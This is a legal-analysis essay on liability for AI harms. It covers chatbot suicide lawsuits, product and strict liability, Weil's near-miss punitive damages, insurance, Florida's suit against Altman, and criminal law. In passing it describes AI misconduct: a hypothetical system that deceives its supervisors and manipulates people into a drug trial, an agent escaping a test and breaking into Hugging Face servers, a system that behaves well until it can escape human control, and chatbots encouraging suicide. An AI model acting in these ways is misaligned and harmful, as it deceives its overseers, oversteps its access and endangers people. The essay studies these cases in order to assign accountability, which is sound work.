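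Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI, in its reply to the Raines, said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it. His history weakens the claim that ChatGPT caused his death. But OpenAI knew that some of its users would be suicidal, so it can't treat them as unforeseeable. The referrals show that OpenAI had built a safeguard, which helps its defence, but they also support the Raines' case because the system could repeatedly detect the danger and still continue the conversation.

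A product can also be defective because the manufacturer didn't warn people about its dangers. A failure-to-warn claim is fairly strong in the Raine case, since parents who knew that long conversations could turn harmful might have stepped in. It looks weak in the Florida case, because an on-screen notice would hardly have stopped a man who wanted to kill people, and the victims would never have seen it.

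### Is a chatbot a product at all?

Judges developed product liability for physical things such as cars and exploding bottles. A client harmed by a service, such as legal advice, normally has to prove negligence. Courts give ideas even more protection from liability. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable under product law to readers who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on its mushroom encyclopedia. But the court suggested that software that fails to do what its makers designed it to do might be a product.

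Joshi's lawyers argue that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a product on its own website, sells it to the mass market and supplies the same version to everyone. These are good points, because the main reason for strict liability is that a manufacturer can spread the cost of accidents over all its customers. The lawyers are less convincing when they argue that ChatGPT resembles a physical object because it has an icon that people tap.

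The most useful ruling so far came in a case against Character.AI, which makes role-playing chatbots. Megan Garcia sued the company after her son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. According to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company argued that product liability law doesn't apply to services like its own. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed the product liability claims to go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it.

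That distinction is hard to apply to a language model. A missing age check is plainly a feature of the app. A chatbot's tendency to flatter people comes from how its makers trained it, but appears only in the words it produces. If courts treat such tendencies as design, most of the current claims can go ahead. If they treat them as ideas, claimants will be left with complaints about age checks, parental controls and alarms.

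### Is a chatbot's answer free speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the power of courts, as well as legislatures, to penalise speech. Character.AI argued that it bars suits over harmful speech, and compared Garcia's claim to failed lawsuits that blamed songs, films and video games for suicides. Judge Conway was not persuaded at that stage. As Futurism quotes her, the defendants hadn't explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind these chatbots.)

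The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, supported an appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). Garcia and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court resolved the question. Conway's ruling doesn't bind the judges in the OpenAI cases. The issue has already come up in Florida, where Joshi has told the court that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

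Defenders of free speech have a serious worry about such lawsuits. Whether or not machines have rights, people have a right to receive information, and a company that faces a lawsuit whenever a reader misuses an answer will make its chatbot refuse many harmless questions. But the First Amendment doesn't protect all speech. In 1997 a federal appeals court let the relatives of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. That publisher, however, had conceded for the purposes of the case that it meant to help criminals, and nobody has shown that OpenAI meant to help anyone kill.

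OpenAI may also invoke Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. Joshi counters that ChatGPT writes its own replies. This argument seems right, since the law protects companies only when they pass on someone else's information.

Neither defence would help a company much in cases involving the dangers that founders talk about most. An agent that runs commands on another company's servers is doing something that would be a crime if a person did it, and its commands aren't protected speech just because they are text.

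### Dynamite, tigers and frontier models

Someone who keeps a pet tiger has to pay if it bites off a neighbour's hand, however strong the cage was. The same rule, called strict liability, applies to people who blast rock with dynamite. American courts call such activities abnormally dangerous if they aren't in common use and create a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil argues that courts should put the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands in the same category.

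He has a good case on the first condition, since leading developers have signed a statement about the risk of extinction. But a court might want evidence of actual injuries, and so far AI has no history of accidents like that of explosives. Whether the second condition is met depends on how you describe the activity. Using a chatbot is now about as common as driving, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, much as few people blast rock even though everyone uses roads.

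Strict liability would be broader than negligence. A developer would have to pay if its system caused the kind of harm that makes such systems dangerous, so it would have to consider whether to build the system as well as whether to run the usual tests. Strict liability probably wouldn't decide the Florida case, because telling somebody when a building is busy isn't what makes frontier AI unusually dangerous. Even a victim of an escaped agent would have to prove causation and loss.

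### Paying for a near miss

Strict liability does little to prevent the worst outcomes. Nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone, and even after a smaller one, a company can't pay more than it owns. Lawyers call a company that can't pay what it owes "judgment-proof." For example, a firm worth $100 billion would go bankrupt after a disaster that cost $200 billion, so liability gives it no further financial reason to avoid one that would cost $10 trillion.

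Weil therefore wants courts to use punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and can't find enough volunteers honestly. Without telling its human supervisors, it manipulates people into taking part, and some participants suffer terrible side effects. The victims can sue for their injuries. But the accident also showed that the system would deceive people to reach a goal, and Weil thinks the company should pay for the risk that such a system would do something far worse.

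Suppose a new system has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is 0.0001 × $10 trillion, or $1 billion. The company has little financial reason to count this harm, because nobody could ever collect the $10 trillion. Suppose the system also has a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident that reveals the same danger. To make the company bear the $1 billion, courts would have to charge it $1 billion ÷ 0.01, or $100 billion, for the smaller accident. The company would then face an expected bill of $1 billion when deciding whether to release the system.

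OpenAI could perhaps pay an award of $100 billion. *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* puts the company's valuation in March 2026 at $852 billion and its revenue at $2 billion a month, so the award would equal a little over four years of revenue. But if the smaller accident had only a 0.1% chance, the award would have to be $1 trillion, which the company couldn't pay. Weil similarly argues that if there are 1,000 warnings for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but that with only ten warnings per catastrophe, they probably can't deter the most extreme risks.

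The Hugging Face break-in suggests that some kinds of warning are common. If the system in the example had a 50% chance of causing a revealing accident instead of 1%, the award would need to be only $2 billion. The scheme works worst against the danger Weil describes, a system aware enough to behave well until it has a chance to escape human control, because such a system might give no warning.

### The case against Weil's scheme

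A court would have to estimate the size of a risk that specialists can't agree on. In the example above, the right award is $100 billion if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, but $1 trillion if it's 1 in 1,000 and $10 billion if it's 1 in 100,000. A jury can't be expected to tell these probabilities apart by listening to experts from each side. Weil accepts that researchers need to develop better methods of measuring such risks.

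American law also limits punitive damages. Courts usually award them only for conduct worse than ordinary carelessness. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A $100 billion award after an accident that did $50 million of damage would be 2,000 times the compensation. A 1993 decision leaves some room for argument, because the same court upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because of the harm the defendant's scheme could have done. But Weil's proposal probably needs new legislation, and the Supreme Court may also have to change its position.

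Another objection is that liability might make developers too cautious. Weil replies that a company will keep releasing systems as long as their benefits exceed their expected harm, and that society should want this. But a company doesn't collect all the benefits. Suppose a medical AI is worth $3 billion to the public but earns its developer only $500 million. If it also creates $1 billion of expected harm, it's worth building, but a developer who has to pay for all the harm would lose money on it. Subsidies or prizes could correct this, and Weil proposes them for safety research. Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules, though they could still be liable for harm their systems cause in other countries.

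A company can add to the danger too indirectly for anyone to sue it. Weil gives the example of Meta's 2024 release of Llama 3.1, a model that anyone could download and modify. If the release helped rivals catch up with a leading company, and that company then carelessly rushed out a product that harmed people, the victims couldn't plausibly sue Meta. They also couldn't plausibly sue a careful company for harm it may have caused by speeding up the AI race.

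In 2024 Anthropic asked California to concentrate on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes" rather than on enforcing rules before any harm occurs. Weil agrees with its preference for deterrence, but points out that Anthropic's chief executive had signed the statement about extinction, and nobody could collect damages after extinction. He argues that a company that takes the danger seriously and rejects rules made in advance ought to support something like his near-miss scheme. Weil accepts that if warnings are rare, governments may need to approve systems before release.

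### Could insurers keep developers careful?

Compulsory insurance is the usual answer when people who cause accidents can't pay for the damage, which is why most places require it of drivers. But people who no longer bear the cost of an accident have less reason to avoid one, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance can make an industry safer despite this problem. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the answer, although he says it didn't fund the research.

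Insurers can charge careless customers more, make them pay part of each loss, inspect them, or refuse to cover them until they improve. In some industries, insurers have also paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter rules. But they have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information.

Trout thinks insurance can do the most good where other pressures on a company are weak. If a product hurts its own buyers, they may stop buying it, so the market already encourages some care. It encourages less when a catastrophe would mostly hurt outsiders. Trout also expects young companies with optimistic founders, in a race for market share, to underestimate rare disasters.

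He doesn't think ordinary insurers will solve this unprompted. He would like governments to require cover only for the catastrophic risks that normal policies exclude. A single specialised insurer would provide it, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. A few large developers would then have a reason to watch one another, because an accident at any of them would cost them all money. Companies couldn't meet the requirement by setting up their own insurer, since that would leave the risk with them.

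Trout finds that this would work best with no-fault liability, exclusive liability, or both. Exclusive liability means that one party, here the developer, is liable for the whole loss. Victims wouldn't have to work out which of many companies and contractors was to blame, and the insurer would know whom to inspect. But a business that used the model recklessly might escape paying.

In an earlier workshop paper from 2024, Trout argued that the developer's liability should also be limited. He took the idea from nuclear power, where American law requires operators to carry insurance but caps what the industry has to pay after an accident. A cap makes a risk easier to insure, because no insurer can promise to pay for unlimited losses. Weil objects that a cap makes sense only if the purpose is to compensate victims and not to prevent disasters.

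With the numbers used above, Weil has the stronger argument. If the law capped liability at $100 billion, insuring a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe would cost about $10 million plus the insurer's expenses. That $10 million is only 1% of the $1 billion in expected harm. But an insurer with $100 billion at stake would still have good reason to inspect the developer's test environments, and without a cap there might be no insurer. Whether that inspection is worth more than the lost deterrence depends on how well insurers can judge a technology that its own makers don't fully understand.

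### An American bill and a European directive

Legislators can settle some of these disputes without waiting for judges. In September 2025, US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which is still a proposal. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. The European Union has already revised its Product Liability Directive, and the new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

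| | AI LEAD Act | EU Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI systems | Almost all software, except free open-source software supplied outside a business |
| Who can claim | Injured people, alone or in groups, and state and federal attorneys general | Injured people, but not companies |
| Grounds | Careless design, poor warnings, broken promises about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect | A defect, with no need to prove carelessness |
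| Proof | The claimant normally has to prove the case | Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link in some difficult cases |
| Limits on escape | Developers can't use contracts to waive users' rights | Developers can't use contracts to exclude liability, but may argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time |

The biggest difference between European and American law is probably in the rules on proof. In Europe, if an AI system is so complex that a claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, she may need to show only that the defect or link is likely. An American family that sues over a language model has to work out from the outside why the model behaved as it did, usually with the developer's engineers on the opposing side.

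The directive also covers systems that learn. A court must consider a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold, and a manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by updates under its control. So the maker of Matthias's self-adjusting lifts couldn't defend itself merely by saying that the lifts had changed since it installed them. It could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country concerned had removed that defence.

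Under the directive, a company can't reduce its liability because someone else's act, such as a user's crime, also contributed to the harm. A European claimant in Joshi's position would still have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect helped to cause the death. The company might also raise the old argument that ideas are not products, because the directive's preamble says that information is not a product. The AI LEAD Act would classify ChatGPT as a product, but American courts would still have to decide how far the First Amendment limits claims about its answers.

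Both measures mainly cover injuries that have already happened, and neither includes Weil's charge for near misses. The directive wouldn't have covered the July break-in even if Hugging Face's servers had been in Paris, because Hugging Face is a company and OpenAI had never put its research model on the market.

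## When can a founder or chief executive be made to answer personally?

A company that loses a lawsuit pays from its own funds. Its shares may lose value, but the winner normally can't take the personal assets of its owners or chief executive. Florida and several of ChatGPT's alleged victims want both OpenAI and Sam Altman to pay. To make Altman pay, they must show that he did something wrong himself or persuade a court to make a rare exception.

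### Why owners don't usually pay

Suppose 1,000 people each put $1,000 into a company, which then causes $100 million of damage. The victims can take everything the company owns, say $1 million, but they can't collect the other $99 million from the investors. Under this rule, called limited liability, owners can lose only what they invested. It lets people invest small sums in risky businesses without supervising the managers or finding out how rich the other investors are. Without it, a botched AI test could bankrupt someone who owned a few shares in the developer.

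Limited liability lets owners keep the profits from a risk while strangers bear part of the losses. In 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed making shareholders pay for injuries their company can't afford, in proportion to their holdings. Each investor in the example would then owe another $99,000. California had a similar rule until 1931, and people still invested there, but ordinary American companies no longer work this way.

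Limited liability protects people as owners, but it doesn't excuse anyone from paying for a wrong they committed themselves. If a bakery's van crushes a car because its mechanic never checked the brakes, the car's owner can sue the mechanic as well as the bakery. She will probably sue only the bakery, because it has more money.

Founding a company is not by itself a ground for liability. Musk co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, so nobody could sue him over a model it released in 2024 merely because he was a founder. A founder who knew about the dangers may deserve moral blame for starting the company, but a legal claim needs a more specific basis.

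### Directing the wrong

The most promising way to hold an executive liable is to prove that they personally took part in the wrong, or ordered or approved it. The claimant must also prove the usual elements of the claim, such as carelessness and causation in a negligence case. Neither a senior job nor general control over the company's strategy is enough.

The Supreme Court of California applied this rule in 1986 to the board of a housing association. After a burglary, a resident known in the case as Frances T. had put up lights outside her home. The board ordered her to disconnect them, and on the night she did, somebody broke in and attacked her. The court let her sue the directors for negligence, because they had allegedly known about the crime problem and had themselves made the decision about the lights. It said directors can also be liable if they knew or should have known of a hazard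 under their control and carelessly did nothing, provided a sensible person with their knowledge would have acted differently.

That last part matters for AI companies, since an executive is more likely to let a dangerous test continue than to order an accident. But personal liability still depends on what the individual executive knew or should have known. Florida's courts apply a narrower test under the state's consumer protection law, asking whether the individual took a direct part in the unfair or deceptive conduct.

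### Piercing the corporate veil

Courts occasionally ignore the legal separation between a company and its owners and make the owners pay its debts. Lawyers call this piercing the corporate veil. The details vary by state, but a claimant generally has to prove that the owner treated the company as an extension of himself, for example by mixing its money with his own or leaving it with far too little for the risks it ran. The claimant generally also has to prove that the owner used the company to commit a fraud or a similar injustice.

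If an AI company ran its most dangerous tests through a subsidiary with $1 million in the bank, and drained the account whenever more money came in, a victim might well be able to pierce the subsidiary's corporate veil and reach the parent company's money. She would have to pierce the parent's veil as well to reach the founder's.

This kind of claim would be weak against Altman because OpenAI is a real business with large revenues, and he told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no shares in it. The suits against him mostly depend on what he himself allegedly did.

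### Suing over failed oversight

Shareholders can sue on a company's behalf when its directors or officers have damaged it. The leading cases come from Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, including OpenAI. *Caremark* (1996) concerned a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after investigations into kickbacks to doctors. The judge said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that alerts them to lawbreaking.

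Under later rulings, shareholders have to prove either that the directors completely failed to set up such a system, or that they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. The directors must have acted in bad faith, which here means knowing that they were neglecting their duty, so carelessness isn't enough. The *Caremark* judge wrote that this may be the hardest kind of claim to win in corporate law.

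Some shareholders have got past the first stage, though. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a claim go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board allegedly had no committee on food safety and no regular way to hear about it. In 2021 a judge allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors over two crashes of the 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. In 2023, in a case about McDonald's, another judge held that officers have oversight duties too, so a chief executive can't leave oversight entirely to the board.

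An AI company whose board had no way to learn that agents were escaping from tests would look a lot like Blue Bell. But *Caremark* claims are mainly about breaking the law. In 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed most of a suit against Citigroup's directors over losses on risky mortgages, reasoning that failing to see a business risk is different from ignoring illegal conduct. A *Caremark* suit may therefore be little threat to a founder who risks everyone's lives without breaking the law.

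The shareholders also have to want to sue. Microsoft, which held about 27% of OpenAI's commercial company after the 2025 restructuring, may not want to, because it makes money from the products at issue. Any damages go to the company, not to the people it hurt, and those people can't bring this kind of claim.

Musk tried another way to hold OpenAI's leaders to account by suing OpenAI and Altman, claiming that they had betrayed the organisation's founding mission by adding a for-profit arm. As Bennett and Holmes report in *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, a judge dismissed the suit after a jury found that he had brought it too late. Because the suit failed on timing, its dismissal is not evidence either way about whether Altman did anything wrong.

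### Florida's ten counts

Florida filed its suit in a state court in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts. In four of them, brought under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, Florida accuses the defendants of unfair, unconscionable and deceptive conduct and of collecting young children's data without their parents' consent. The other six are for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares).

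Nine of the ten counts are against Altman as well as five OpenAI organisations. The exception is the fraud count, which is about OpenAI's assurances that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers.

The most important allegation against Altman concerns GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024. Florida alleges that OpenAI learned Google was about to release a new model, moved its own launch to the day before Google's, and cut months of safety testing to one week. When safety staff asked for more time, Altman allegedly "personally overruled them". Florida also alleges that he personally chose which features went into ChatGPT.

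Several other allegations are about Altman's honesty. In December 2022 he allegedly told OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4, some of which it had not approved. In 2023 he allegedly told OpenAI's president that a company lawyer had advised that another model needed no safety review. The lawyer replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". Florida also alleges that Altman pledged 20% of OpenAI's computing power to a team working on the control of future AI, but the team received 1 to 2%.

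The state also describes attempts by employees to remove Altman from his first company, Loopt, and his departure from the investment firm Y Combinator. These stories won't help it much in court, because American rules of evidence generally don't let a party use someone's character to prove what he did on a particular occasion, and neither episode hurt anyone in Florida.

Besides compensation, Florida wants punitive damages and permanent court orders against the practices it describes, including the collection of data from children under 13 without proper notice and consent. It doesn't ask the court to remove Altman from his job.

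Florida alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT's users in the state are under 13. If a court counted 20,000 of those children as one violation each, the civil penalties Florida seeks could reach $200 million, at the maximum of $10,000 per violation. A violation is "willful" under the Florida law if the defendant knew or should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive, so Altman couldn't avoid a penalty just by showing that nobody had told him.

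### From state court to federal court and back

OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that the count about children's data was a federal matter because it relies on breaches of a federal privacy law, according to Breckenridge's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida had written in its complaint that it was making no federal claims. The state called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused the company of trying to delay the case, according to *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (Mealey's, 2026).

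In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court. *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) gives two reasons. The federal court had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims that merely rely on a breach of federal law, and the federal law doesn't displace state law so completely that the claims become federal ones. By then, more than three months after Florida sued, no judge had considered whether anyone did wrong.

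On 28 September, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI and Altman. That motion is the latest event listed in Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026), and no court appears to have ruled on Altman's personal liability.

Altman could still argue that a Florida court has no power over him because he lives in California. Character.AI's two founders made this argument in the Garcia case, saying they had no connection to Florida and that there was no reason to pierce the corporate veil to create one, according to *Individual Defendants Push Jurisdiction Flaws In AI Product Liability Suit* (Mealey's, 2025). Florida has tried to preempt the argument by alleging that Altman personally directed conduct that reached people in the state. If the court rejects Florida's position, it will dismiss the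 claims against him without ruling on his conduct, though people could still sue him in California.

### The private suits, and California's

Many private claimants have already sued Altman in California. He is a defendant in the cases that a San Francisco judge combined early in 2026, including the Raines' (*OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, Daily Journal, 2026).

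Another private claimant is Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder. In the *Complaint* that Tech Justice Law and another law firm filed for him, he alleges that GPT-4o encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ and then encouraged him to attempt suicide in March 2025. His lawyers say they are suing Altman as the executive who "personally directed the reckless strategy" of rushing the release.

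Elizabeth Mall, who was wounded in the Florida State shooting, makes a more cautious claim. She is suing OpenAI over defective products and for aiding and abetting the attack, but accuses Altman only of negligence.

| Suit | Claims against Altman | What he allegedly did | What the claimant wants from him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida Attorney General | Nine of ten counts | Overruled safety staff, chose features, misled the board | Damages, including punitive damages, penalties and court orders |
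| Lines (Tech Justice Law) | A defendant in a suit over defective design, poor warnings, negligence and unfair competition | Overruled his safety team and cut months of testing to a week | Damages and court orders |
| Mall (*Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*) | Four negligence counts | Took part in "overruling or minimizing safety concerns" | Damages, but no punitive damages for now |
| California, November 2026 | None | No act that it uses to make him a defendant | Nothing |

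California's choice to name only OpenAI organisations in its suit makes sense given what is publicly known. The suit is about the Hugging Face attack, and no published account shows what Altman had heard beforehand. By contrast, the claimants in the GPT-4o cases say they can point to a decision he made himself. California also sued unnamed defendants, which usually lets a claimant add people later if the evidence implicates them. The state may also be able to control what Altman does without suing him, because an injunction against a company generally binds executives who know about the injunction.

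### Did Altman overrule his safety staff?

Three suits make much the same allegation about GPT-4o, but they aren't three separate pieces of evidence for it. Florida and Lines both then quote the same OpenAI employee, who said that people "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe". This is good evidence that OpenAI hurried, but the employee doesn't mention Altman. Mall makes the allegation "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they believe but can't yet prove. Florida uses the same phrase for everything in its complaint except the defendants' public statements. Emails and sworn testimony could settle whether the allegation is true, if the cases get that far.

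Besides proving that Altman overruled his safety staff, the claimants would have to show that a reasonable executive with the same information would have waited. A chief executive has to decide when testing should stop, and safety staff can nearly always use more time. If Altman really cut months of testing to a week to beat Google by a day, a jury might easily conclude that a reasonable executive would have waited.

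They would also have to show that longer testing would have prevented the harm. This is harder, because OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o after the launch. Lines says updates in November 2024 and January 2025 made the chatbot more emotionally engaging, so he may need to prove that Altman directed those updates too, or that a longer test in May 2024 would have revealed the same fault.

Lines also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". But the fuller quotation in *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* shows that OpenAI was writing on 29 April 2025 about an update from "last week". Lines's suicide attempt was a month earlier. Earlier versions may have had the same fault, but the admission doesn't prove that they did.

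Florida has a similar problem with the Florida State University shooting. The state lists several people who used GPT-4o, including Adam Raine, but not Phoenix Ikner. Unless Ikner also used that model, its hurried launch doesn't connect Altman to the attack.

OpenAI said in 2024 that it hadn't cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Altman has defended releasing systems and learning from their use "while the stakes are relatively low", as Florida quotes him. After the head of a safety team resigned in May 2024 and complained about OpenAI's priorities, Altman wrote that "we have a lot more to do". During the trial of Musk's suit, he called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person".

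If judges accept OpenAI's argument that it had no duty to warn anyone about the Florida State gunman, that should also help Altman, because he can't be liable for directing conduct that wasn't legally wrong.

### Would personal liability make AI companies safer?

OpenAI takes in $2 billion a month, or $100 million about every day and a half, so it can treat a $100 million award as a cost of doing business and pass some of it on to customers. The shareholders who bear the rest may have had no say in the decision that led to the award, and the executive who made it may have left with his bonus. If the executive has to pay the judgment himself, the penalty falls on the person who could have chosen differently.

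The argument for holding Altman personally liable is about deterrence. It has little to do with compensation, since OpenAI can pay most victims without his help. If a disaster were big enough to bankrupt the company, his money wouldn't go far, because even $2 billion would cover only 1% of a $200 billion loss.

Personal liability could drive out careful leaders and leave companies with those who worry least about the risk. Suppose a job pays $5 million a year and carries a 2% yearly chance of a $200 million judgment. The expected cost is $4 million a year, so a candidate who takes the danger seriously has little reason to accept. A candidate who thinks the chance is only 0.2% sees an expected cost of $400,000 and takes the job.

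This effect would be smaller if courts punished only careless leaders, because a careful candidate could expect to win. But juries judge these decisions after something terrible has happened, when earlier warnings look obvious. Delaware faced this problem in 1985, when its Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union liable for approving the company's sale too hastily. Directors' insurance was already becoming expensive, and in 1986 the legislature let companies waive their directors' liability to shareholders for carelessness, though these waivers don't affect claims by injured outsiders.

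Personal liability can also give executives a reason to avoid learning about dangers. If a claimant has to prove that an executive knew about a danger, the executive is safest when nobody sends him reports. A "should have known" rule like the one in Florida's consumer law removes part of this advantage, and *Caremark* removes a little more by making it legally risky to have no reporting system. Neither stops an executive from asking his staff to raise concerns by phone instead of email to avoid a written record.

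The most practical objection is that the executive may never pay. Delaware law lets a company cover damages that an officer owes to outsiders if he acted in good faith and reasonably believed he was serving the company's interests. That probably covers an honest but careless decision to launch a product. So if a jury ordered Altman to pay Lines $10 million, OpenAI could probably reimburse him, making the judgment a business cost after all. Insurance can cover shareholder claims. Boeing's directors settled the suit over the 737 MAX for $237.5 million, and insurers paid.

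Punitive damages are harder to pass on, because Florida and California both forbid people to insure against them for their own misconduct. Mall's decision not to seek punitive damages for now could therefore affect Altman's personal finances more than the number of counts against him.

Britain has dealt with some of these problems in banking. Since 2016 each senior manager of a bank has had to answer for a stated part of its business. When that part breaks the rules, regulators can fine the manager if they show he didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. The bank may not pay the fine for him or arrange insurance against it. A similar rule for AI companies could make one executive responsible for keeping agents inside their test environments. That executive would have had a strong reason to make sure the alarm of 27 June reached him. But a founder could give the job to a subordinate and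 keep setting the pace himself, so the rule would also need to make the chief executive answer for how fast the company moves.

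## Could building a dangerous AI system be a crime?

Criminal liability is the legal threat a rich founder would find hardest to pass on, because a company can reimburse an executive for damages, but the executive must serve any prison sentence himself. It is also the hardest to impose, because of what a prosecutor has to prove.

### The guilty act and the guilty mind

Most crimes require both a guilty act and a guilty mind. The guilty act is what the defendant did, such as taking someone else's wallet. The guilty mind is the mental state the law requires, such as meaning to steal it. Someone who takes another person's wallet by mistake has done the act without the guilty mind, so they haven't committed theft.

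Intent is easy to find when a person uses an AI system as a weapon, because the law already punishes people who commit crimes through unwitting helpers. Krook gives the old English case of Saunders, who handed his wife a poisoned apple. She did not know it was poisoned and gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but did not convict his wife. Similarly, a developer who ordered an agent to break into Hugging Face would be as guilty as if he had typed the commands himself.

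But developers rarely want a crime to happen. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and returns weeks later to find that it is running a pyramid scheme and has hired people online to do the physical work. The agent committed the act, but the law does not recognise it as having a mind, and neither the user nor the developer intended a crime.

Krook considers five scenarios with four actors in each: the user, the AI agent, the developer and the people the agent hires. Only one of the 20 combinations has a clearly guilty actor, a user who deliberately orders a crime. In ten others, guilt depends on what the actor knew or how careless they were, and in the remaining nine Krook finds nobody to convict. Five of those nine are the AI agent, so the count overstates the gap in criminal liability. Still, the developer isn't clearly guilty in any of the five scenarios.

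The Hugging Face break-in shows the same difficulty. The main federal law against hacking punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. No published account suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended the access, so a prosecutor would need an offence that requires less than intent.

### Reckless killing

In November 1942 a fire at the Cocoanut Grove nightclub in Boston killed 492 people, many of them trapped behind locked or hidden exits. The owner, Barnet Welansky, was in hospital that night. A jury still convicted him of manslaughter, and the judge sentenced him to 12 to 15 years. He controlled how the club operated and had left his customers without a safe way out, although he hadn't wanted anyone to die.

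Many American states define recklessness much as it is defined in the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law that legal scholars published in 1962. Under the code, people are reckless only if they knowingly run an unjustifiable risk and doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. Someone who kills recklessly is guilty of manslaughter.

Like Welansky, a founder who sets the budget and pace for testing can be responsible for how the business is run without being present. But the locked doors at Welansky's nightclub were a specific danger with an obvious link to the deaths. A prosecutor couldn't rely on a founder's general warnings about AI, and would have to prove that the founder knew about the risk in the particular test or release that killed someone.

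Krook thinks chief executives who have predicted that AI may end the world have already admitted that the harms outweigh any benefits. That doesn't follow, because they can still argue that the benefits justify the risk, and a jury would have to decide whether going ahead was reasonable.

### Punishing the risk itself

Endangerment offences match what critics of AI companies object to more closely than manslaughter does, because they don't require a death. In New York it is a crime to recklessly create a substantial risk of serious injury, even if nobody gets hurt. In Florida, exposing someone to injury through "culpable negligence", meaning gross carelessness, is punishable by up to 60 days in jail.

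California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has no general offence of this kind. But under a 1990 law, a manager who knows of a serious concealed danger in a product or business practice, and doesn't report it to the state and warn affected employees within 15 days, can go to prison for up to three years. The law covers only dangers that an agency on its list already regulates, and an AI agent that escapes from a test doesn't clearly fall under any of those agencies.

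Legislators wrote endangerment laws for conduct such as firing a gun near houses or racing a car through a town, where anyone can see the danger without an expert. For an AI test, the prosecutor would have to prove that the risk was real. A founder's public estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe would be good evidence of his state of mind, but little evidence that his company's test was dangerous. A man who pulls the trigger of an empty gun that he thinks may be loaded could be morally reckless and still be innocent of New York's offence, because he put no one at risk.

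In 2018, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show. She pleaded guilty to endangerment under Arizona law in 2023 and got three years of probation. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever the computer was driving, and federal investigators criticised the company's safety culture. But a county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. If criminal law treats AI tests the same way, it will mostly punish the engineer on duty rather than the company.

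### When the company is the criminal

A company can also be guilty of a crime. Under American federal law, it is generally liable for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. A federal appeals court went further in a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, which had failed to report large cash withdrawals by one customer. The court let the jury treat the bank as knowing everything its employees knew between them, even if no single teller knew both the facts and the reporting rule.

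In OpenAI's case, this would combine what one team learned about the message board in May with what the on-call staff learned in June. It would help prove only offences based on knowledge, because combining what people knew doesn't produce an intention that none of them had.

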